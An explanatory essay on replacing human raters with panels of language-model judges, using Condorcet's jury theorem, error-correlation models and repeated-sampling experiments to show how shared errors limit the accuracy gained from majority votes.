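# Language-model judges as juries: correlated errors and the case for replacing human raters

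## The jury argument and the proposal to let models do the rating

Large language models are trained first to predict text, and then to give answers that have been judged good. Developers originally paid people to make these judgments, but now give part of the work to language models. They sometimes ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and take the majority verdict. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, offers a reason to trust that verdict. It shows that if many voters are each right somewhat more often than wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority can be right nearly always. But language models have a good deal in common, so their mistakes may be related.

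### How ratings train a model

After its first stage of training, a language model tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful or biased speech. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, human annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as which of two replies is less harmful. Second, if several annotators ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

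The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. Each output gets a number r, and training picks the numbers that best fit the recorded choices if

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%. Raters never see most of the outputs the language model produces during reinforcement learning. The reward model scores these by extrapolating from the comparisons it was trained on, so a mistake that many raters share can spread well beyond the items they rated.

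Raters literally vote only when several of them judge the same item. When each item has one rater, the reward model averages across raters, because it has to fit a single set of scores to labels from many people. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Coyne's analysis covers these methods too, because they also depend on who makes the comparisons and how the developer combines them.

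### Models in the rater's place

AI feedback changes the first of Coyne's steps and can leave the others unchanged. A developer gives a language model the prompt, two candidate replies and a written criterion, asks which reply is better, and records the answer in place of the human label. A model used this way is called a model judge. The term also covers models that grade outputs only for evaluation, not training. A panel is a group of model judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined.

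The best-known early version of the proposal to let models do the rating came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues (2022) had a model write replies to harmful requests, criticise each reply against a principle from a written list, and rewrite it. They trained the model on the rewritten replies. Then they had a model compare pairs of replies under principles from the same list, and used its choices as the training signal for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, so the method replaced only some of the human raters.

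In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) at Google trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on a model judge's preferences, then asked people to compare each with a baseline trained on neither. The evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the baseline in 71% of comparisons and the one trained on human feedback in 73%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Because people did the final scoring, this is better evidence than if the model judge had scored the results of its own feedback. However, the study tested only one judge, so it doesn't show what more judges would have added.

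Developers publish incomplete accounts of how they train their models, but several describe using models as judges. The method closest to a jury is in the technical report on V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. For open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek had V3 evaluate replies by voting and used the results as feedback in V3's training. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 describes a related method for tasks such as creative writing, in which the model compares pairs of its own outputs using written rubrics. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data for its successors, including rankings of possible responses. In all three cases, the judge is the model being trained or a close relative of it.

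Panels of models from several developers are more familiar in evaluation. The reasoning, as Kohli (2026) describes it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is that models from different providers have different training data, so they should make different errors, which a majority vote should cancel out. Kohli tests this on nine judges from seven model families.

### What model judges have going for them

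The most obvious attraction of model judges is their low cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label from their model judge cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. Human labelling also becomes laborious when each item needs more than one opinion. The datasets in Kohli's study carry 100 human labels per item, so a sample of 1,000 items represents 100,000 human judgments. Nine model judges produce 9,000 verdicts on the same sample and can be rerun whenever the instructions change. Kohli ran three versions of the prompt, which would be expensive to do with 100 people per item.

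Speed also matters, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model and therefore the outputs that need rating. A model judge can grade new outputs as they appear, while human raters would always be somewhat behind.

Model judges are also consistent in a narrow sense. Developers can set a model to choose its most probable answer every time, which removes most of the variation between runs, and the judge applies the same written criterion to the last item as to the first. Fewer than 0.1% of the judgments in Kohli's study came back in a form that the software could not read. But a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, so running it again won't expose them.

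*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This is a good reason to think that one strong model can replace one human rater on that kind of question. But it gives no reason to think that several models can replace several human raters, because two models could each agree with people 85% of the time and disagree with them on the same 15% of items.

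### The Condorcet jury theorem

The case for asking several judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. He considered a group that must choose between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Suppose that each voter is right with probability p, that p is the same for everyone, and that the voters' successes and failures are independent. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

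$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. It multiplies the number of ways to pick k voters by the probability that those k are right and the rest are wrong. The sum runs over every k that makes a majority. Condorcet showed that if p is greater than one half, P rises as n grows and approaches 1.

If nine voters are each right 68% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 87% of the time. That figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly five voters are right (0.192), six (0.272), seven (0.248), eight (0.132) and all nine (0.031). A larger jury of equally accurate voters does better still.

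| Independent voters, each right 68% of the time | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 25 | 97% |

Kohli's nine judges average roughly 68% accuracy on a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 87% figure illustrates how much a yes-or-no panel with that accuracy would gain if its members erred independently. It is not a forecast for this benchmark, because the benchmark has three possible labels.

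Adding two voters to a jury of odd size can change the result only when a single vote separates the sides. The other votes then cancel out and one remaining vote decides, so the majority is right with probability p, the accuracy of each voter. The two new voters correct a wrong majority with probability (1−p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1−p)². At 68% accuracy, these probabilities are 0.148 and 0.070. Extra voters help whenever p is above one half, because they are then more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one.

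If independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. For example, when nine such voters are each right 32% of the time, their majority is right about 13% of the time. When voters differ in accuracy, adding some who are much less accurate than the existing members can also make the majority less accurate.

The usual modern version of the theorem assumes that votes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one rater's vote gives no information about another's. This condition allows for harmless agreement, since two good raters will often agree simply because both tend to find the right answer. Under this assumption, two raters who are each right 68% of the time, whichever answer is correct, would agree on about 56% of yes-or-no items (0.68² + 0.32²). Agreement well above that level means that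 their errors coincide more often than they would by chance.

The competence condition also becomes stricter, since each rater must now beat chance whichever answer is correct. A rater who always picks the longer of two replies, in a set where the longer reply is better 70% of the time, scores 70% overall but is wrong whenever the shorter reply is better. A large jury of such raters would be no more accurate than one of them.

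The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) separates two conclusions that Condorcet's result combines. The first is that larger groups are more reliable, which the entry considers defensible on suitably revised assumptions. The second is that very large groups are practically infallible, which it calls untenable. Anyone who wants to rely on a panel of models needs only the first conclusion, that several judges are better than one.

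### From juries to democracy

Epistemic democracy is the view that collective procedures are justified at least partly because they tend to find correct answers. The label dates from the 1980s, and Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's 1986 formulation. On Cohen's account, decisions can be correct by a standard that is independent of the vote's outcome. A vote expresses a belief about what meets that standard, rather than a preference, as in other theories. Voters also revise their beliefs partly in response to what others believe. Jury theorems fit this view well because they relate the accuracy of individual beliefs to the accuracy of the group.

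The philosopher Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, points out that a coin flip between two policies is perfectly fair, yet hardly anyone would accept it as a way to make laws. People evidently want a procedure that also tends to get things right. In his view, a decision's legitimacy comes partly from the general reliability of the procedure behind it, which must also be fair. A wrong decision can therefore still be legitimate, and even a good democracy will pass some bad laws. Landemore, in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, appeals more directly to Condorcet, arguing that majority rule is valuable partly because, other things equal, it gives a group its best chance of picking the right answer. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, reinterpret independence and competence so that jury theorems might apply to real electorates, for which the original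 assumptions are too restrictive.

Some epistemic democrats do not want to rely on Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund later rejected its assumption that voters are competent, and Henry Richardson rejected its assumption that they are independent. John Rawls had already raised doubts about independence in 1971.

### The argument, with people and then with models

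The theorem entered the debate about AI through the question of whose judgments should shape a model's behaviour. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider it as a reason to let the affected public decide, on the ground that a large electorate tracks the moral facts better than a few experts do. Coyne finds a narrower use for it inside the training pipeline. Where annotators supply evidence about an objective fact, "Condorcet-style reasoning" may justify keeping the majority label and discarding the split behind it. For a choice between two answers, the argument runs as follows:

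1. Each item has a correct answer, which does not depend on how anyone votes.
2. Each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, whichever answer is correct.
3. Once the correct answer is fixed, the raters' votes are independent of one another.
4. So the majority is more reliable than a single rater, and grows more reliable as raters join.

Steingrüber and Baum are wary of the jury argument. They think that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's original assumptions, and that anyone who uses a weaker version has to show that its assumptions hold in the case at hand. They add that the argument requires the moral question under vote to have a correct answer, which is in tension with the uncertainty about moral facts that draws many people to democratic methods. They also warn that supporters of rule by experts could use the same theorem by limiting the electorate to experts.

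That last objection also leads to an argument for using models. The mathematics does not require the voters to be citizens, or even human. If a majority of annotators can be relied on because it is accurate, then so should a majority of model judges that meet the same conditions, and the models are far cheaper.

Having a model do the rating makes the existence of a correct answer neither more nor less doubtful. That premise is easiest to defend for factual questions and hardest for the open-ended ones on which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use model judges. Developers can measure competence by comparing a judge's verdicts with trusted labels, and on many tasks current models clearly beat chance. Independence is the premise under examination, and running the judges separately, so that none sees another's verdict, does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point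 about human voters, noting that a secret ballot stops them from influencing each other but that shared evidence and shared habits of thought can still lead them to the same mistake. Model judges are trained on overlapping text, and repeated runs of one model differ only in the randomness of the sampling. If nine judges with 68% accuracy always erred on the same items, their majority would also be right 68% of the time.

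## How correlation limits a majority

Most real panels lie somewhere between fully independent errors and identical ones. The usual measure of where a panel lies is the error correlation ρ, the correlation between two judges' records of being wrong (1) or right (0) across items. If each judge has an error rate of q, then

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Two judges with error rate q are both wrong on a share q² of the items if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and on a share q if they always err together (ρ = 1). At an error rate of 32%, both would be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 19% if ρ were 0.39.

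### The effective number of votes

Suppose a panel has k judges, all with error rate q, and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. On each item, some share of the judges will be wrong. Adding judges is supposed to keep this share close to q, so that it rarely passes one half. The variance of the share measures how widely it spreads around q.

A single judge's record has variance q(1−q). The variance of a sum is the total of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here there are k variances of q(1−q) and k(k−1) covariances of ρq(1−q). Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average:

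$$\text{Var} = \frac{k\,q(1-q) + k(k-1)\,\rho\, q(1-q)}{k^2} = q(1-q)\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

If ρ is zero, the variance is q(1−q)/k, which shrinks towards zero as judges are added. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρq(1−q), however large the panel is.

The effective number of votes is the number of uncorrelated votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's average does. Setting q(1−q)/k_eff equal to the variance above gives

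$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| 31 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2.6 | 1.11 |

With ρ = 0.39, going from nine judges to 31 adds only about a quarter of an effective vote. This correlation would fit Kohli's finding that nine model judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. When some pairs of judges are more correlated than others, the average correlation over all pairs replaces ρ, provided the judges have the same error rate.

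A majority's accuracy depends on how often the share of wrong votes exceeds one half, but the formula for effective votes describes only the variance of that share. Two panels with the same variance can have wrong majorities at very different rates, so nine judges with 2.2 effective votes may be more or less accurate than two or three independent judges. To tell such panels apart, one has to know what makes the judges err together.

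### Evidence that misleads every judge

Judges can make correlated errors without influencing one another. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. The economists still read the same figures and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most will make the same wrong forecast. Weather that gives them all headaches could also make their errors coincide.

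The figures, the theories and the weather are common causes, meaning that each influences several judges at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events coincide more often than they would by chance, and neither affects the other, they have a common cause and are independent once that cause is fixed. So the economists' votes should be independent given everything that influences more than one of them, even though they are not independent given only that a recession is coming.

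One source of error that model judges share is the item itself. Every judge on a panel reads the same prompt, candidate replies and criterion. If one reply states a falsehood fluently, most of the judges may miss it.

Dietrich and List (2004) model such a common cause in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In Condorcet's model, each juror's vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty, whereas in theirs the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the votes through the evidence. The evidence usually points to the truth, but it can mislead, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer should infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote to acquit too. Under Condorcet's independence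 condition, the first ten votes would not change what the observer expects of the eleventh.

Dietrich and List define competence as the ability to read the evidence. For any body of evidence there is an ideal interpretation, the best that anyone could give without knowing the truth, and each juror has a better than even chance of matching it. In the simplest version this chance is the same number p for all evidence. Let m be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and let P_k be Condorcet's probability that a majority of k independent jurors is right when each is right with probability p. Then the jury's verdict is correct with probability

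$$m\,P_k + (1-m)(1-P_k)$$

The jury is right when the evidence points to the truth and most jurors read it well, or when the evidence misleads and most jurors misread it. As the jury grows, P_k approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches m. Extra jurors therefore reduce errors in reading the evidence but don't correct for misleading evidence. If evidence misleads in one case in five, no jury of this kind can do much better than 80%, and a very large one will be right almost exactly 80% of the time.

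Misleading evidence also limits how much confidence a unanimous verdict deserves. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and that the evidence is misleading 20% of the time in either case. Then a unanimous guilty verdict never justifies more than 80% confidence that the defendant is guilty, even from a jury of ten million. In Condorcet's model, confidence would approach certainty as the jury grew.

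Condorcet's theorem requires competence, meaning that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and independence between votes. Both premises must hold with the same things fixed. If only the correct answer is fixed, the judges are plausibly competent, but their votes are not independent. Fixing the whole item may well make the votes independent, but on some items the judges will be more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in the working paper *Jury Theorems*, describe this as a tension between the two premises.

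### Three panels with similar correlations

Three hypothetical panels show how much the pattern of shared errors matters. In each panel, the kind of item is unrelated to which of the two answers is correct, so every judge beats chance in either case. The panels therefore meet Condorcet's competence condition and violate only the independence condition.

In case A, each judge is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of items and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%, and the judges are independent given the item. A single judge is right 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.2). The covariance between two judges' correctness is the variance of their accuracy across items, which is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.2)² = 0.0676. Dividing this by the variance of one judge's correctness, 0.72 × 0.28, gives a correlation of ρ = 0.335. A majority of nine judges is right on 99.4% of the first group of items and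 2% of the second, or about 80% overall.

Many model judges always give their most probable answer, so a given judge answers a given item the same way every time. For these judges, an accuracy of 0.2 on an item means that one in five judges in the population gets it right. Adding a judge to the panel means drawing another from that population.

In case B, each judge is again right 72% of the time, but all items are equally hard. On a random 33.5% of items, all the judges copy a single verdict, and on the rest they decide independently, so ρ is again 0.335. A majority of nine is right 72% of the time when the judges copy and 92.4% of the time when they decide independently, which makes it right on about 86% of items overall (0.335 × 0.72 + 0.665 × 0.924).

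In case C, each judge is right with probability 0.95 on 60% of items and with probability 0.4 on the other 40%. A single judge is right 73% of the time, and the same calculation as in case A gives ρ = 0.37. A majority of nine is right on practically all of the first group but only 27% of the second, so its overall accuracy is about 71%, lower than that of a single judge.

| Panel | ρ | Effective votes of nine | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | 31 judges | Limit |
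|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Case A: a few badly misleading items | 0.34 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Case B: occasional copying | 0.34 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Case C: many mildly misleading items | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, but it does not determine how accurate the majority is. Cases A and B have the same individual accuracy, error correlation and effective number of votes, yet the majority of nine judges is right about 80% of the time in case A and 86% in case B. Nine judges in case B do almost as well as five independent judges with the same individual accuracy. In case A they do slightly worse than three independent judges, and in case C they do worse than a single judge.

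The share of misleading items determines how accurate the majority of a large panel can be. An item is misleading if most judges of the kind in question are more likely to get it wrong than right. Misleading items make up 20% of the items in case A and 40% in case C. In case B, they are the 9% of items on which all the judges copy a wrong verdict. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the limit in the table.

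Accuracy declines in case C because extra judges matter only when the vote is close. Nine judges split five to four on about 42% of the misleading items but on fewer than 0.1% of the others, where nearly all the judges are right. Two more judges will therefore almost never change a verdict except on a misleading item, where they are more likely to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one than the reverse. Going from one judge to three helps slightly because the two added judges can correct some of the mistakes a single judge makes on the other items, but very few of those mistakes remain after that.

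Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which the decline is slower. Each voter is right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 49% of the time on the others, averaging 74%. A group of nine does less than half a percentage point worse than one voter, but a very large group is right only half the time, because it gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong. Problems that voters get right just under half the time would harm an electorate far more than a panel of nine models. In case C, accuracy on the misleading items is low enough to matter for panels of the size developers might use.

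The pattern of errors also affects how reliable a lopsided vote is. If nine independent judges with 72% accuracy agree unanimously, and either answer was equally likely beforehand, they are right about 99.98% of the time. In case A, a unanimous panel is right 87% of the time. In case B, it is right only 75% of the time, because most unanimous verdicts there come from copying. An eight-to-one vote in case B is right 99.9% of the time, because a single dissent shows that the judges decided independently. A user who doesn't know which pattern a panel follows could therefore be badly wrong to treat agreement as a measure of confidence.

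### When large correlated groups still find the truth

In all three panels, each item has its own accuracy, and the judges vote independently with that accuracy. In case B, the accuracy is 1 when the judges copy a right verdict and 0 when they copy a wrong one. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that any unlimited supply of interchangeable judges has this structure. Judges are interchangeable if swapping some for others would leave all the probabilities the same. Krishna Ladha used the theorem in 1993 to prove a jury theorem for correlated votes, and Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalised his result.

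Their own main result gives conditions under which a majority becomes more reliable, or at least no less reliable, as the group grows, even if voters do worse than chance on some problems. Votes must be independent given the problem, and all voters must be equally accurate on any given problem. Across problems, an accuracy of 0.6 must also be at least as common as 0.4, 0.8 at least as common as 0.2, and so on for every pair that sums to 1. The majority's accuracy then approaches the share of problems on which voters beat chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance.

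One of their illustrations has six kinds of problem:

| Voters' accuracy on the problem | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A single voter is right 57% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is right 65% of the time, which is the combined share of the first three kinds. The gain is modest, but a real group might satisfy the premises behind it.

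Neither case A nor case C meets the condition on accuracy. Case A has items with an accuracy of 0.2 and none with 0.8 to balance them, yet nine judges still do better than one. So the condition is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. It is also hard to check, because a developer would have to know how accuracy varies from item to item, which a judge's average benchmark score doesn't show.

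A large group can approach certainty even when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose judges are always right on 40% of items and right 55% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 73% and their error correlation is about 0.25, so the effective number of votes can never exceed about four. But the judges are more likely to be right than wrong on every item, so the majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the panel grows, though slowly: nine judges reach only 77%. Dietrich and List describe broadly similar behavior in earlier models, including one that Ladha published in 1992, where jurors follow opinion leaders or a few dominant schools of thought. In those models, dependence slowed the approach to certainty but did not lower the limit, as long as the correlation was not too high.

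Another route to the truth is for the average correlation to fall as the group grows. Marcus Pivato proved that if the average covariance between voters becomes small in a large population, then some voting rule will almost certainly find the right answer. The variance formula shows why this works for majority voting when average accuracy stays clearly above one half. As the average correlation approaches zero, so does the variance, and the share of right votes settles near the average accuracy. For judges with accuracy p, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit on the majority's error rate that holds for any pattern of dependence:

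$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With 72% accuracy and an average correlation of 0.02, a very large panel errs on at most about 8% of items. With the correlation of 0.34 from cases A and B, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out no error rate. The effective number therefore provides a guarantee only when the correlation is small.

Pivato's condition is more plausible for a large population than for a panel of models. If each citizen's errors depend only on those of a few friends and neighbours, most pairs of citizens make unrelated errors, and the average correlation falls as the population grows. To meet the condition, a panel of models would need a continuing supply of new judges whose errors are only weakly correlated with those of the existing judges.

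Bezalel Peleg and Shmuel Zamir studied juries with general forms of dependence in which the voters may also act strategically. A voter who cares only about the group's verdict should consider the case in which the other votes are tied, because that is the only case in which one more vote changes the verdict. Peleg and Zamir give conditions under which such voters have an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no voter gains by departing alone) in which the majority becomes reliable as the jury grows. Strategic voting matters less when a developer asks a model judge for its own verdict without describing the other judges or the voting rule.

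All these results concern very large groups. For small ones, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a formula for equally accurate jurors with the same correlation between every pair. It also assumes that there are no higher-order correlations, which means roughly that once one knows how jurors err in pairs, there is nothing further to learn about how they err in groups. In the notation used above, the majority is right with probability

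$$P_k - \tfrac{1}{2}(k-1)\,\rho\,\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{dP_k}{dp}$$

The first term is Condorcet's result for independent jurors. The second is a penalty that grows with the correlation. For three jurors, the formula simplifies to

$$p + p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3\rho)$$

Three jurors therefore beat one only if the correlation is below one third. If each juror is right 55% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, a jury of three is right 54.5% of the time and a jury of five 52%. As Kaniovski and Zaigraev proved in 2011, a correlated jury can be less accurate than a single juror and can become less accurate as it grows.

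The penalty depends heavily on the assumption about higher-order correlations. In this model, three judges with 72% accuracy and a correlation of about one third gain nothing by voting, whereas in cases A and B they gain five or six percentage points. The formula also applies only to weak correlations, because stronger ones would give some outcomes a negative probability. The largest permitted correlation lies between 1/(k−1) and 2/(k−1), depending on the jurors' accuracy. For nine judges with 72% accuracy, it is about 0.22, so the formula can't describe the nine judges in case A or case B. Kaniovski and Zaigraev therefore recommend their model for committees, not electorates.

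### An error floor for panels of language models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, apply the common-cause idea to language models. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for each item and gets the item wrong if the score is below a threshold. The score of judge j is

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j$$

Here U is the same for every judge and represents how easy the item is, while ξ_j is specific to judge j. Both are standard normal. The correlation between two judges' hidden scores is r, which is generally larger than the error correlation ρ, measured only from whether the judges were right or wrong.

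If each judge has accuracy α, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(1−α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Once U is fixed, the judges' errors are independent and have the same probability. By the law of large numbers, a very large panel then gets an item wrong exactly when that probability exceeds one half, which happens when U is below Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√r. So as judges join, the panel's error rate approaches

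$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

This floor is the share of misleading items in their model. It is above zero whenever r is above zero, because a normal distribution always includes some items hard enough to mislead most judges. The floor falls to zero as r approaches 0 and rises to the error rate of a single judge as r approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that all judges have the same accuracy, above one half, and that every pair has the same hidden correlation. It also assumes that the two answers are correct equally often and that the judges' errors don't depend on which answer is correct. Under these conditions, following the majority is the best way to combine the votes, so no other rule could get below the floor.

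Turkmen and colleagues fitted the model to twelve language models on 8,366 true-or-false questions that they made from MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset. The average hidden correlation was 0.55, which implies that even an unlimited panel of judges with 72% accuracy would be wrong about 22% of the time. This error limit is close to that of case A, and the corresponding error correlation ρ, about 0.35, is close to the value in cases A and B. When the language models classified film reviews as positive or negative, they were 91% to 96% accurate and the average hidden correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, an unlimited panel of judges with 94% accuracy would reduce the error rate only from 6% to about 5%.

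The model's fit to the medical questions is some reason to take it seriously. Turkmen and colleagues set its correlations using only pairs of language models, then compared how many of the twelve language models erred on the same question in the real data and in data simulated from the fitted model. The two distributions matched closely. The model had not been adjusted to fit these counts, so the match is better evidence for it than its agreement with the pairwise error rates. The counts also show how often most of the judges are wrong at once, which is the difference between case A and case B.

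Their results for actual panels also level off. The lowest average error was 16.3%, with a panel of five, while the best single model erred on about 17% of questions in one of the runs. The error rate rose again beyond five models, partly because their method estimates the best answer separately for each possible pattern of votes. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of which rarely or never appear in the data. The real models also differ in accuracy and in how strongly they correlate with one another. The results are therefore consistent with a floor on the error rate but do not establish its level.

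Other kinds of dependence need not produce a floor on the error rate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes panels in which how judges influence or resemble one another depends on which answer is correct. In some of these panels, every judge beats chance, but a rule that treats the votes as independent still gets a constant share of answers wrong as judges are added, because it gives correlated agreement too much weight. A rule that accounts for the dependence makes fewer and fewer errors as judges are added, because the pattern of agreement helps to reveal the correct answer.

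## Copies and near-copies of one model

The easiest way to enlarge a panel is to run one model several times, with only the random choice of words differing between runs. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always produces its most probable next word, and at higher temperatures it produces less probable words more often. Taking the most common answer from several runs is called self-consistency, and many developers treat it as a safe way to improve accuracy.

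### Where repeated samples converge

For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each run on a given yes-or-no item has the same probability p of giving the right verdict. If the random draws are separate, the runs on that item are independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the binomial model behind the theorem then describes the samples exactly, although it is only an idealisation for most panels. It stops being exact if the prompt, model version or serving conditions change between runs.

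Only the theorem's other premise can fail. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on one item, 0.6 on a second and 0.3 on a third.

| Samples | Majority right, p = 0.9 | Majority right, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% | 16% | 61% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73% | 10% | 61% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% | 2% | 62% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | under 0.1% | 66% |
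| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

With enough samples, the majority is right on the first two items and wrong on the third. Voting removes the random variation between runs but leaves the model's bias, its tendency to favour a particular answer to each item. On the third item, the model was right only through random variation, so voting makes the result worse. The average improves only because the first two items together gain more than the third loses.

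*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the vote converges on whichever answer the model gives most often. With more than two possible answers, the right one can therefore win even if the model gives it less than half the time. For example, a right answer given 40% of the time will win if the wrong answers are split 35% and 25%, but not if one of them has 45%.

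A user can't tell from the votes whether the model is usually right or usually wrong on an item. Ten samples split seven to three just as often when p, the chance that a sample is correct, is 0.3 as when it is 0.7. The two cases differ only in which side is more likely to be right, and a user who already knew that would not need the vote.

### Experiments with repeated calls

How much voting helps depends partly on how often a model changes its verdict. On a single item, going from one call to three changes the probability of a right answer by

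$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Replacing one call with a majority vote of three changes the expected accuracy on an item by at most p(1−p), where p is the probability that a single call is correct. This limit is half the probability that two calls disagree. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses it to estimate the value of extra calls from only two calls per item. When Liu asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whether a sentence answered a question, two calls at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on about 0.6% of items. Voting over three calls could therefore change the model's accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, or less than half a point after allowing for sampling error.

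Two calls can also show that voting will help. Three calls are guaranteed to beat one if the average call is right more than half the time and pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. In two tests that met these conditions, Liu found that a third call raised accuracy by 3.2 and 4.7 points. Both tests ran at a temperature of 2, which makes a model's answers unusually variable. Raising the temperature can also lower the accuracy of a single call, so some of the gain from voting may only make up for accuracy lost to the high temperature.

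The gains can disappear at ordinary settings. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents, and taking the majority of three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. One of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the same answer all twelve times on each of the 30 test questions, so a majority vote could not have changed its answers.

The clearest evidence that voting can do harm comes from hard science questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Majority voting among the samples lowered the probability of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. The largest drop on a single question was 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the gains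 tended to be larger than the losses.

These figures are for models answering questions, not grading replies, and the questions were very hard for both models. The same set would probably contain fewer misleading items for a stronger model. But the results also show that agreement can be a poor indicator of accuracy. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time for one model and 29% for the other. Bahuguna then checked whether the probability that the better model assigned to its chosen answer could separate right samples from wrong ones. That probability helped across different questions, but not between samples of the same question, which is the comparison voting requires.

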